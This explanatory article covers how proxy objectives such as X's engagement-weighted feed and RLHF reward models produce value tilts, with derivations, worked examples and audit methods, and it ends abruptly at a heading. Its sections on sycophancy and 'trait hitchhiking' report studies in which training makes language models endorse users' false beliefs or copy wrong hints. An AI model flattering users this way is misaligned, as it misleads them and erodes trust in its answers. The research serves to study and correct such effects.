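# How Proxy Objectives Favor Particular Values That Nobody Chose

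## What a proxy objective is and what counts as a value tilt

Engineers who build systems that learn from data have to give those systems something to maximize. What the engineers or users care about is usually hard to measure, so the engineers optimize a measurable quantity in its place, called a proxy objective. A social media company may want people to find their feed worth reading, but it measures engagement, which includes clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. A company that trains a chatbot wants helpful answers, and it collects ratings from people who compare answers. Optimizing a proxy objective can produce a value tilt, which is a systematic difference, in an identifiable direction, between the values that a system's outputs favor and those of some stated baseline.

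X, formerly Twitter, orders its For You feed partly by how likely a user is to reply to each post. People reply to friends, and they also reply to argue. A reply to an infuriating post gives the ranking model much the same signal as a reply to a pleasant one, so the model predicts more replies to infuriating posts and ranks them higher. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found that replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement they recorded among American users. The ranking weights that Twitter published in 2023, however, counted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect that arguing with posts leads people to see more posts they want to argue with, but they have not tested this causally.

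Japanese data suggest that the behavior a platform counts affects which posts it favors. In *From Detection to Characterization*, Qi, Ito and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to find ragebait, meaning posts written to draw attention by provoking anger, and ran it on 17.4 million posts from 2022 and 2023. Ragebait gathered likes at about the same pace as other posts but gathered replies and quote-posts faster. Anger appeared in 26.6% of the replies to ragebait and 4.3% of the replies to other posts. Some of that gap comes from the method, because the labels depended on whether a post seemed likely to anger readers. It is harder for the labeling to explain why ragebait gathered replies faster but not likes. Ranking posts by replies would therefore give ragebait a fair advantage, which it would mostly lack if the platform ranked by likes.

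### How a recommender ranks and how a language model learns

Training produces a policy, the system's probabilistic rule for choosing outputs. A chatbot's policy assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible answer y to a prompt x. A feed's policy chooses an ordering of posts, with much less randomness.

A recommender system selects items for a person, often without any query. X (2026) described its own in the notes to a code release in May. The system gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows and adds posts by strangers that resemble what the user has engaged with before. It drops duplicates, old posts and blocked authors. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, then reads the user's past engagement and estimates the probability of fifteen actions for each remaining post, including a like, a reply, a repost, a pause to read, a mute and a report. The score of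 a post is a weighted sum:

score = Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. The system makes a few adjustments, including one that keeps a single author from filling the screen, then sorts the posts by score and shows the top ones.

Changing the weights can reverse the order of two posts. Suppose one post has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while another has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. If both actions have a weight of 1, the first post scores higher, 0.11 to 0.07. If the reply's weight rises to 27, the second scores higher, 0.85 to 0.37. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that Twitter kept these weights outside its code because engineers change them often. He adds that the code alone cannot show what the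 feed amplifies, since the probabilities come from models that learn from users' past behavior.

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example answers. Next, human or AI raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r. Typically, the modeled probability that answer A beats answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Preference optimization then moves the model being trained, called the policy, toward answers that raters preferred or that score highly. Developers limit how far the policy may move from its starting point to increase reward, and λ denotes this optimization strength.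 When the ratings come from people and the final training uses reinforcement learning, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some methods train on the comparisons directly, without a reward model. For agents, which carry out long tasks such as writing software, the reward often comes from an automatic check that the task is complete.

The proxy in a feed is the weighted sum. RLHF has two proxies. The reward model's score approximates the raters' choices, and those choices approximate helpfulness. A value tilt can enter at either step.

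### Schwartz's circle, and agency and communion

Naming the direction of a tilt requires a list of values. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, define values as "what a person or group of people consider important in life", which is broad enough to cover almost anything. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory is more structured. Its current version has 19 basic values in four groups, and researchers have tested it in many countries. The table follows the version that Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) used to label posts in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*.

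| Group | Values |
| --- | --- |
| Openness to change | Self-directed thought (forming one's own ideas), self-directed action (deciding what one does), stimulation (novelty and excitement), hedonism (pleasure) |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success by social standards), dominance (influence over others), resources (wealth), face (reputation) |
| Conservation | Personal security, societal security, tradition, rule conformity (keeping laws and obligations), interpersonal conformity (not upsetting people), humility |
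| Self-transcendence | Caring (devotion to people close to one), dependability (loyalty and responsibility), universal concern (equality and justice for all), preservation of nature, tolerance |

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighboring values share a motivation, so a person who ranks tradition highly tends to rank rule conformity highly too. Values on opposite sides conflict, as self-enhancement does with self-transcendence and openness to change does with conservation. The circle describes people's priorities, but a single post can express values from opposite sides. For example, a post about a sister who has just qualified as a doctor can express both achievement and caring. Still, a feed has limited space near the top, so giving more of it to one side of the circle will often leave less for the other.

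The same list can describe the values of people and of texts, which is much of its appeal. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues measured people's values with a 57-item questionnaire and had a language model score each post from 0 to 6 on every value. A zero meant that the post either did not express the value or contradicted it.

A study that reports only totals for Schwartz's four groups of values cannot settle whether engagement and similar objectives favor pleasure and achievement, as people often say. Schwartz puts these two values in different groups, and he places pleasure, which he calls hedonism, near the border between openness to change and self-enhancement. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues make a related claim, that engagement ranking gives disproportionate weight to short-term individualistic values such as enjoyment and novelty. The audit of X's feed only partly supports this claim.

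Other research uses two broader dimensions, agency and communion, terms that the psychologist David Bakan introduced in 1966. Agency concerns individual goals and ability, and communion concerns relationships and care. Self-enhancement is close to agency, and self-transcendence to communion. Conservation fits less well, since a person can follow rules and keep traditions without much warmth toward anyone. Broad dimensions can also hide opposite shifts in the values they group together. In Schwartz's theory, both conservation and self-transcendence are collectivist, but Epstein and colleagues found that X's feed amplified conservation and demoted self-transcendence.

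### Goodhart's law and errors that lean

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once authorities use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Clickbait is a familiar example. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes how early recommenders often ranked items by the chance of a click, which rewarded arresting headlines over good articles. Designers turned to reading time and other signals that were harder to game, and later to classifiers trained on examples people had labeled as clickbait. Each fix can cause new problems. For example, switching from clicks to time spent in an app may reduce clickbait but increase compulsive use.

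Goodhart's law says that the proxy and the target come apart, and it leaves open where the outputs go. Write the proxy as the target plus an error:

proxy = target + error

Suppose first that the error is pure noise, unrelated to anything in a post. Some users reply by accident, and others lose their connection before they can reply. A system that picks the highest-scoring posts will then pick many that were lucky and are worse than their scores suggest, but the noise won't tilt its picks toward tradition, ambition or anything else. Now suppose that posts insulting a rival group draw extra replies whether or not readers are glad to have seen them. This error favors a particular kind of post, so the system will promote that kind every time it sorts by score, and collecting more data will only make the estimate of the tilt more precise.

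Errors that lean in one direction are the main source of the tilts discussed here, but a tilt can also occur without any error. If people who follow a wide mix of accounts want to read more about caring than those accounts post, a perfect ranking would tilt toward caring compared with an unranked feed. It would be odd to call that a fault. We can tell the two cases apart only by looking at what the feed is compared with.

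### The choice of baseline

Researchers who study feeds usually use the chronological feed, which shows the latest posts from the accounts a person follows, as a baseline. Amplification is how much more often the ranking algorithm shows some kind of content than this baseline does. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the two feeds for 806 Twitter users recruited in February 2023, using the first ten posts in each person's ranked timeline and the ten most recent posts from the accounts that person followed. The comparison holds constant whom people follow, which matters because someone who follows angry accounts will see angry posts under any ranking.

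Milli and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm might surface more emotional posts because users would have chosen those posts themselves if they had finer control. So they also asked people whether they wanted to see more posts like each one. These answers are stated preferences, whereas engagement ranking optimizes for revealed preferences, which are inferred from behavior. Economists have traditionally trusted revealed preferences more, because survey answers may predict behavior poorly or reflect what respondents think the researcher wants to hear. But someone who replies angrily to a post may not want to see more like it.

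For a language model, the natural baseline is the model before the training stage under study. Comparing it with the model after that stage shows what the stage added. A study has to specify which model it uses as the baseline, because "base model" can refer to a model fresh from pretraining or to one that has already learned from example answers. A third option for either kind of system is a population average from a survey of one country or many.

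These baselines can give different results for the same system. In a hypothetical feed, 30% of the posts express tradition, while the accounts the user follows mention it less often.

| Baseline | Share of posts that express tradition | Tilt of the feed at 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chronological feed | 20% | 10 points toward tradition |
| What this user says she wants | 30% | None |
| What the average user says they want | 40% | 10 points away from tradition |

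All three rows are correct, and a headline could report any of them. The same disagreement can arise with language models. If a model's answers favor achievement exactly as much after preference optimization as before, that stage has produced no tilt. The answers may still favor achievement far more than the public does because of the model's pretraining text.

Actual studies seldom have such common units. A questionnaire measures how important tradition is to a person, which is different from the share of posts about tradition that the person would like to read. Epstein and colleagues therefore correlated the rank order of each user's 19 values with the order in which the feed amplified them. A rank correlation shows whether the priorities agree, but not how large a disagreement is.

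No baseline is neutral. A chronological feed gives the most space to whoever posts most, and a pretrained model reflects the leanings of the people who wrote its training text. Users' stated values are closer to what they would defend on reflection, but they are general, and someone who values tolerance may have good reasons to read intolerant posts. Researchers pick the baseline that fits their question, and their finding holds for that baseline.

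### Outputs, users and what nobody chose

A tilt is a property of what a system shows or says, and finding out whether it changes people's own values takes separate evidence. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the ranked feed engaged more and moved toward more conservative political opinions. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), which puts the number of participants at nearly 5,000. Measuring only the feed would not have revealed this difference. Political opinions are also narrower than basic values,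 which may move more slowly or not at all.

"Nobody chose" applies here only to the value tilt. People at X did choose to rank by engagement, and somebody set the weight on replies. Epstein's explanation for the first choice, in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), is that engagement is easy to measure. The tilt followed from how users behave and required no decision about tradition or caring. X has also removed most of the places where such a decision could be written down. According to its 2026 notes, engineers eliminated every hand-built feature and left the model to learn relevance from what each user has liked, replied to and shared. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues observed that even designers are often unclear about which values their metrics represent.

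A company that downranks posts it has labeled as hateful has deliberately chosen a value to promote. Declining to choose one does not make a ranking system neutral, because the system still has to optimize something.

A company can also learn that its proxy has a tilt. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait and that the company knew angry replies were bringing people more of it. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as saying that in July 2026 X multiplied the reply predictor's influence by 15 when the post came from a friend, and that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude, which is X's own figure. X could have adjusted the weights all along, and it is harder to say that nobody chose a tilt when the company could foresee it and change the weights.

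## How optimization turns a small correlation into a value tilt

A proxy that leans slightly toward some value can produce outputs that lean heavily toward it. The size of the lean in the outputs depends on how hard developers optimize, and for language models a short formula relates the two.

### The exponential formula

Developers usually train a policy to maximize its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

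average reward − (1/λ) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting policy and π is the policy in training. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is the average, over answers drawn from π, of the logarithm of π divided by π₀, and it equals zero only when the two policies are the same. A larger λ makes the penalty cheaper, so the policy can move further in pursuit of reward. The policy that maximizes this objective is

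π_λ(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(λ × r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where r(x, y) is the reward for giving answer y to prompt x. The new probability of an answer is its old probability times the exponential of λ times its reward. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* gives a short proof. Rearranging the formula to express the reward in terms of π_λ, then substituting that into the objective, leaves a constant minus (1/λ) × KL(π ‖ π_λ), which is largest only when π equals π_λ. Physicists know the result as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and language-model researchers largely rediscovered it, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026). Some papers write β for λ, while *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) uses β for the weight on the penalty, so a large β means weak optimization.

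The proof in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) assumes a finite set of answers and a policy that can assign them any probabilities. Real training only approximates the formula, because a neural network cannot adjust each answer's probability separately and developers stop training before the optimum.

Now let v(y) be the amount of some value in an answer, such as a score from 0 to 6 for achievement. To see how its average changes with λ, take the logarithm of the formula:

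ln π_λ = ln π₀ + λr − ln Z

When λ rises a little, the right-hand side changes at the rate r − E_λ[r], where E_λ means the average under the policy at strength λ. An answer therefore gains probability if its reward is above the policy's current average and loses probability if its reward is below it. Weighting each answer's change in probability by v and adding up gives

dE_λ[v] / dλ = E_λ[v × r] − E_λ[v] × E_λ[r] = Cov_λ(v, r)

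The left side is the rate at which the average amount of the value v changes as optimization gets stronger. The right side is the covariance of v and the reward under the current policy, which is positive when answers that express more of v tend to earn more reward. This holds even if the reward doesn't measure v and nobody has thought about v. If clear, correct answers happen to mention achievement more often than muddled ones, rewarding clarity and correctness will also make answers mention achievement more often.

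For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the covariance is p(1 − p) × gap. Here p is the share of answers with the trait, and the gap is their average reward minus the average reward of the others.

### From 55% to 98%

Suppose that raters pick a reassuring answer over a candid one 55% of the time. Under the usual reward-model formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, the reassuring answer then earns the logarithm of those odds, ln(0.55/0.45) or about 0.20, more than the candid one. If the starting policy gives each answer half the time, the formula produces these shares:

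| λ | Odds of reassuring to candid | Reassuring share | Rate of increase, in points per unit of λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 2.1 |
| 20 | 55 to 1 | 98% | 0.4 |

At λ = 1, the policy reassures people as often as raters chose reassurance. With stronger optimization, it reassures them almost every time, even though raters chose the candid answer 45% of the time. The last column is the covariance, which shrinks as candid answers become rare.

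The value of λ means little without the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling λ, so two developers who both report λ = 10 may be optimizing to very different degrees.

### Agreement with the user

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used this mathematics to determine when training makes a model more likely to endorse a false belief that the user states or implies. For a single prompt, agreement rises exactly when the average of exp(λr) is higher among agreeing answers than among correcting answers. When λ is small, this reduces to comparing ordinary average rewards.

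The two versions can give different results because exponentials give great weight to the highest rewards. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeing answer earns a reward of 1, while correcting answers usually earn 0 but occasionally earn much more. If 1% of correcting answers earn 3, the rest earn 0, and the policy starts with an even split, agreement rises to 70% at λ = 1 but falls to 20% at λ = 3, where the few high-reward corrections dominate. A tilt measured under light optimization can therefore reverse under heavy optimization.

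They then trace the reward gap to the raters' preferences. With unlimited data and preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model, the average reward gap equals the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. The gap therefore depends on how strongly raters prefer one answer to the other, as well as how often they prefer agreement. If they mildly prefer most agreeing answers but almost always reject a few terrible ones, the average gap can be negative. The bias has no fixed political or factual direction. If raters favor whatever the user believes, a reward model can learn to favor agreement even from data that cover both sides of an issue equally.

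Shapira and colleagues tested how common such gaps are by adding a user's mistaken guess, or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", to factual questions. For each prompt they generated 128 answers, telling the model to endorse the user's position in half of them and correct it in the other half. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for three reward models with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. Some of the gap may reflect style, since a model told to support the user may also write more warmly or confidently, which the experiment did not control for.

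A second experiment used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model had favored agreement and less sycophantic where it had favored correction. The researchers had measured the gaps on answers from a different model, so the result shows that the direction of the gaps carried over. They also found more sycophancy in a model trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, than in the supervised model it started from. That comparison is weaker evidence for the mechanism, because the reward model had favored correction on most prompts, and the formula would not predict an overall rise from the number of prompts alone.

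Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction to training. Among all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting policy, they look for the one closest to the ordinary RLHF result. Developers can reach it by subtracting a fixed amount c from the reward of every agreeing answer to such a prompt:

c = (1/λ) × ln(average of exp(λr) for agreeing answers / average of exp(λr) for correcting answers)

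If this is negative, c is zero and training proceeds as usual. In the reassurance example, treating reassurance as agreement makes c about 0.20, the same as the advantage the raters gave it. A single penalty for all false-belief prompts can replace the separate ones, but it prevents a rise only on average, not on every prompt.

The correction does not change the starting level of sycophancy. It also requires a detector that can recognize agreement, including agreement expressed through tone or selective framing. Training against an imperfect detector may teach the model to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction, but they cite earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

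### Tilts under an accurate reward

A tilt can arise without biased raters. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each training question came with a hint from the user, and the researchers varied how often the hints were right. When the hints were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. When the hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, changing the hint had almost no effect on the answer.

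With four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, so copying a hint that is right half the time beats guessing. The reward accurately measured correctness, but in the training questions correctness was correlated with agreeing with the hint. The formula above treats each prompt separately, so it would not predict that copying spreads to questions with wrong hints. But a neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a habit that is rewarded on some prompts can spread to others where it is not.

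Soubki and colleagues describe these changes with the Price equation, which the evolutionary theorist George Price published in 1970. Any training update changes the average trait score by the covariance between each answer's trait score and the factor by which the update multiplied that answer's probability. This holds even without a KL penalty or an exponential formula, as long as each answer's trait score stays fixed. In the hint experiment, the equation's estimate of the final change in sycophancy came within 0.033 of the measured change. However, the equation can only be applied after an update, because computing the factor requires the updated model.

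Forecasting requires further assumptions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a replicator equation, another tool from evolutionary theory, to predict the results of reinforcement learning from the model as it was before that training. After the developers fitted one constant on a single run, their predictions of reward gains in 318 runs had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. A behavior's initial frequency and its advantage under the reward together predicted how its frequency would change better than initial frequency alone, and the developers used such predictions to suppress habits like unnecessary formatting. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes another way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

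### Showing only the top-scoring items

A feed does not multiply probabilities by an exponential. It scores a pool of posts and shows the best. Best-of-N selection is a simple version of this, and Shapira and colleagues prove that it changes the average of v by

N × Cov(v, U^(N−1))

where U is the fraction of candidates that score no higher than the item in question. Raising U to a high power leaves almost all the weight on items near the top, so the change depends on which values are common among the best-scoring candidates. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), best-of-N selection and exponential reweighting also produced the same pattern of reward gains as the amount of comparison data grew. A feed is a looser match, because it shows many posts at once and applies other rules, but the dependence on top scores remains.

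The table is based on a pool in which half the posts are provocative and scores follow a bell curve. In the middle column, provocative posts score slightly higher on average, by a fifth of a standard deviation. In the right-hand column, they have the same average as other posts, but their scores are 20% more spread out.

| Posts shown | Provocative share, higher average | Provocative share, wider spread |
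| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 50% | 50% |
| Top 10% | 59% | 60% |
| Top 1% | 63% | 76% |
| Top 0.1% | 66% | 88% |

In the right-hand column, being provocative has no correlation with the score across the whole pool. Provocative posts still fill most of the top places because more of them score extremely well, and users never see the ones that score extremely badly. An audit that compares only average scores would miss this. The tilt is also stronger when a platform picks ten posts from ten thousand than when it picks ten from a hundred, even if the scores follow the same distribution.

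### Values the proxy leaves out

Covariance describes what happens to a value that correlates with reward. A proxy can also affect values it omits, if they compete with the ones it measures. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes, each of which makes people better off when it increases. Resources are limited, so people cannot have unlimited amounts of every attribute. A designer gives a machine a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps improving the proxy.

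Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the machine could score higher by reducing it and spending the freed resources on a measured attribute, so the process would not have settled.

One of their examples is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement quality. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best achievable total is 20, with 5 for each attribute. Maximizing the proxy puts about 7.1 on each measured attribute and nothing on the others, for a total of 14.1. If the system starts with 2 on each measured attribute and 6 on each of the others, its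 total is 16. Optimizing the proxy can raise that total at first, but the total still ends at 14.1.

The second theorem gives conditions under which utility eventually falls below any chosen level. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. When both conditions hold, the result applies to every choice of measured attributes, as long as the proxy omits at least one attribute and never changes.

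These assumptions fit some systems better than others. Values compete for limited space in a feed, but the share of posts about caring cannot fall below zero. A chatbot's answer can often express two values at once, so values compete less there. The KL penalty also keeps the policy well short of the extreme, because the exponential formula never reduces an answer's probability to zero at any finite λ.

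Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show two ways to avert the loss in their model. The machine can hold the omitted attributes constant while it improves the others, which is difficult when nobody has a list of what was omitted. Alternatively, people can keep revising the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most, but this works only if the machine changes the world slowly enough for them to respond. Economists have long studied a similar problem in contracts, which cannot specify every outcome, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) treats reward functions as incomplete contracts.

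Rewarding something that does not belong in the proxy can do as much damage as leaving something out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyzes a machine that can pursue a valuable goal or stay in a state that is useful only as a step toward it. Reaching the goal earns a large reward, followed by a long period without one. If the proxy adds a twentieth of that reward for each moment in the intermediate state, the machine gets the most proxy reward by staying there indefinitely. The example depends on the long wait after success, but it shows that a small error in the reward can cause a large error in behavior.

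### When no tilt appears

A value unrelated to reward should stay where it was. Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a language model while they trained it on math word problems. Features that were positively correlated with reward at the start generally became more active, and negatively correlated ones became less active. Features with almost no initial correlation stayed near their starting levels overall, though some moved temporarily. But zero correlation does little to prevent a tilt under strong selection if the value is more common among the very best scores, as the provocative posts with the wider spread illustrate.

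Weak optimization also leaves little tilt. With a reward gap of 0.20, the share of reassuring answers rises only from 50% to 55% at λ = 1, and the gap may be much smaller where preferred and rejected answers express nearly the same values. However, developers sometimes train in rounds, starting each round from the policy the last one produced. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), which studies image generators, warns that tilt can accumulate this way. If the reward stays the same, ten rounds at λ = 1 multiply the odds as much as one round at λ = 10, and the share of reassuring answers reaches 88%.

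Finally, optimization changes a trait's share slowly when nearly all of a policy's answers have the trait or nearly all lack it, because the factor p(1 − p) is then close to zero. Shapira and colleagues note that a model that confidently gives the right answer, whatever the user believes, has almost no sycophantic answers for training to amplify. If only one answer in a thousand is reassuring at the start, λ = 10 raises the share to only 0.7%, and reaching an even split takes a λ of about 34. If the starting policy never gives a reassuring answer, the share stays at zero under the formula for any λ.

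## How to detect the value tilt of a feed, a reward model or a trained policy

Developers rarely know how closely each value tracks the reward, so they usually can't predict a tilt from that covariance. Researchers instead measure tilts directly, using methods that depend on what they can access. Studying a feed takes only a browser extension, studying a reward model takes a copy of the model, and studying a chatbot takes its answers or, for finer measurements, the probabilities it assigns to them.

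### Matched feeds

An audit of a feed begins with two samples of posts from the same person's account, one ranked and one chronological. For the 2026 study of X's feed, 715 American users answered a values survey and installed a browser extension that collected posts from their For You and Following feeds. The extension collected the posts in September and October 2024, and the researchers matched the sample to quotas for ethnicity, gender and partisanship, according to 404 Media. According to Stanford HAI, the researchers then scored the posts in both feeds on Schwartz's values and compared the scores with each user's survey answers.

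A simple way to express the result is an amplification ratio for each value:

amplification = share of ranked posts expressing the value / share of chronological posts expressing it

A ratio of 1.5 for tradition means that posts about tradition are 50% more common in the ranked feed. The researchers reported in Fast Company Middle East that X's algorithm was most likely to amplify posts about tradition, rules and a safe society.

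Auditors can do this with automated accounts instead of human volunteers. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes accounts that split their browsing sessions evenly between the two feeds.

The main weakness of the comparison is that a For You feed includes posts by strangers, which a Following feed leaves out. If strangers post about tradition more often than the accounts a user follows, the ratio will exceed 1 even if the algorithm ranks posts at random. An auditor can separate the effect of ranking from the effect of including strangers by counting only the For You posts from followed accounts, but this ignores every post by a stranger.

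The measured tilt also depends on how many posts are sampled. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) used an extension of the same kind to collect an average of 207 For You posts and 776 Following posts per user, far more than someone sees in five minutes on the app. Because selection is strongest at the top of a ranking, an average over 200 posts can understate the tilt of the first ten.

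### How well a language model labels values

These audits rely on a classifier because nobody can label hundreds of thousands of posts by hand. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues give GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the text of a post, its images and a description of any link. The prompt also contains definitions of the 19 values and two posts that the researchers labeled. The model scores the post on all 19 values at once. For example, a post about how its author became an Amazon vice president scored 6 out of 6 for achievement, 5 for self-directed action and 0 for caring.

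To check such scores against human labels, Epstein and colleagues had 1,079 Americans rate 30 posts each, after a short training and a test of whether they understood the values. The raters first marked broad groups of values, then looked only at the values within those groups. This saves time, but a rater who overlooks a broad group gives every value in it a zero.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared GPT-4o with these ratings on 4,562 posts, each with at least four raters. They measured how far GPT-4o's score was from the raters' average, and how far each rater's score was from the average of the other raters. The mean error was 0.95 points for GPT-4o and 1.07 for an individual rater.

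They report that GPT-4o did worse than people on only three values: stimulation, hedonism and achievement. That would be awkward, because these are the values that engagement ranking supposedly favors. Their appendix, which covers 4,503 posts, has different results:

| Value | Error of one person | Error of GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stimulation | 0.93 | 1.05 |
| Hedonism | 1.23 | 1.02 |
| Achievement | 0.93 | 0.98 |
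| Personal security | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Tradition | 1.05 | 0.80 |
| Rule conformity | 1.05 | 0.83 |
| Caring | 1.62 | 1.31 |
| All 19 values | 1.07 | 0.95 |

Here GPT-4o does worse than people on personal security and better on hedonism. The main text reports 0.21 as the largest gap in people's favor. The appendix reports a hedonism gap of the same size in GPT-4o's favor, so the main text may have swapped the two hedonism figures. A second measure in the appendix, which penalizes large errors more heavily, also favors GPT-4o on hedonism. GPT-4o's reported weakness on hedonism is therefore doubtful, and its weakness on achievement is small.

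Beating one person is a fairly easy test, though, because people disagree a lot about which values a post expresses. When Epstein and colleagues compared how two people ranked the 19 values in the same post, the average rank correlation was only 0.201, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. GPT-4o, with no labeled examples, agreed with individual people even less, at 0.165. Further training on 600 posts that raters had agreed about raised this to 0.294. A version that also adjusted to each rater, based on 25 calibration questions, reached 0.334.

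These correlations make agreement look worse than it is. Most posts express few values, so most scores are zero, and a single disagreement can reorder the whole list. If one rater sees only caring in a post and another sees only dependability, 17 of their 19 scores match, yet the correlation is slightly negative. If neither sees any values, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined and the analysis drops the post. Epstein and colleagues therefore use the correlations to compare methods, not as absolute measures of agreement.

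Some of the disagreement comes from the raters' own values. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement, stimulation and dominance, how strongly raters held a value predicted how readily they saw it in posts. An average over many raters therefore depends partly on who the raters were. All of them were American, and the posts came from X.

#### When labeling errors matter

An audit can use an inaccurate classifier if its error rates are the same in both feeds. Suppose that 20% of chronological posts and 30% of ranked posts express tradition. A classifier that catches 80% of these posts and wrongly flags 10% of the others will flag 24% of the chronological feed and 31% of the ranked feed. The measured amplification ratio is 1.3 instead of 1.5, so the audit understates the tilt but gets its direction right.

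Errors that differ between the feeds are more dangerous. Suppose the true share is 20% in both, but the ranked feed has more angry posts about crime, which confuse the classifier. If it wrongly flags 20% of the remaining posts in the ranked feed but only 10% in the other, it will report shares of 32% and 24%, and the audit will show a tilt that doesn't exist. Epstein and colleagues found that raters departed from the consensus about equally often in the two feeds. That is reassuring about the human labels, but it doesn't test GPT-4o's labels.

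Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also tested whether readers could recognize a feed sorted by the classifier's scores. They sorted posts from each participant's feed by the score for one value and showed the result beside X's own ranking. The 141 participants picked the value-sorted feed in 76% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. They could not reliably identify it for stimulation, resources or interpersonal conformity. For stimulation, the classifier may have scored posts inaccurately, or X's ranking may already have contained so much novelty that sorting for more made little difference.

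### Scoring every word with a reward model

A reward model can score any answer, so an auditor can test every possible one-token answer to a question. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and every language model has a fixed vocabulary of them. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) used this method, called exhaustive token search. The auditor asks a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", scores each token as the answer, and sorts the tokens by reward. Because the search covers the whole vocabulary, no one-token answer can score higher than the top entry.

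To turn a sorted list of words into a measure of values, Christian and colleagues matched the words to two dictionaries compiled by psychologists. One lists words for agency, such as "success," and communion, such as "friends." The other covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. They then compared the typical rank of each group of words across ten reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and some on Google's Gemma models. Ranks are safer to compare than raw scores because each reward model has its own scale.

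The agency dictionary includes the stem "win" followed by a wildcard, which would also match "winter" and "wing," so the researchers wrote out the plausible endings by hand.

Half of the 54 versions of the question asked for the worst thing instead of the best. These negative versions are a useful control because a reward model might favor warm words whatever the question. For agency and communion, the difference between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models reversed on the negative versions, as a difference in values should. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference kept the same direction, so part of that result may reflect a general preference for certain words.

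The method's main limitation is that it tests only one-word answers. People ask chatbots for advice, code and explanations, and a reward model may score an essay about freedom quite differently from the word "freedom." An earlier study by some of the same researchers searched for high-scoring answers of up to about nine tokens and found similar patterns, which slightly reduces this concern. A high reward also matters only if the policy might give that answer.

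### Two policies as an implicit reward

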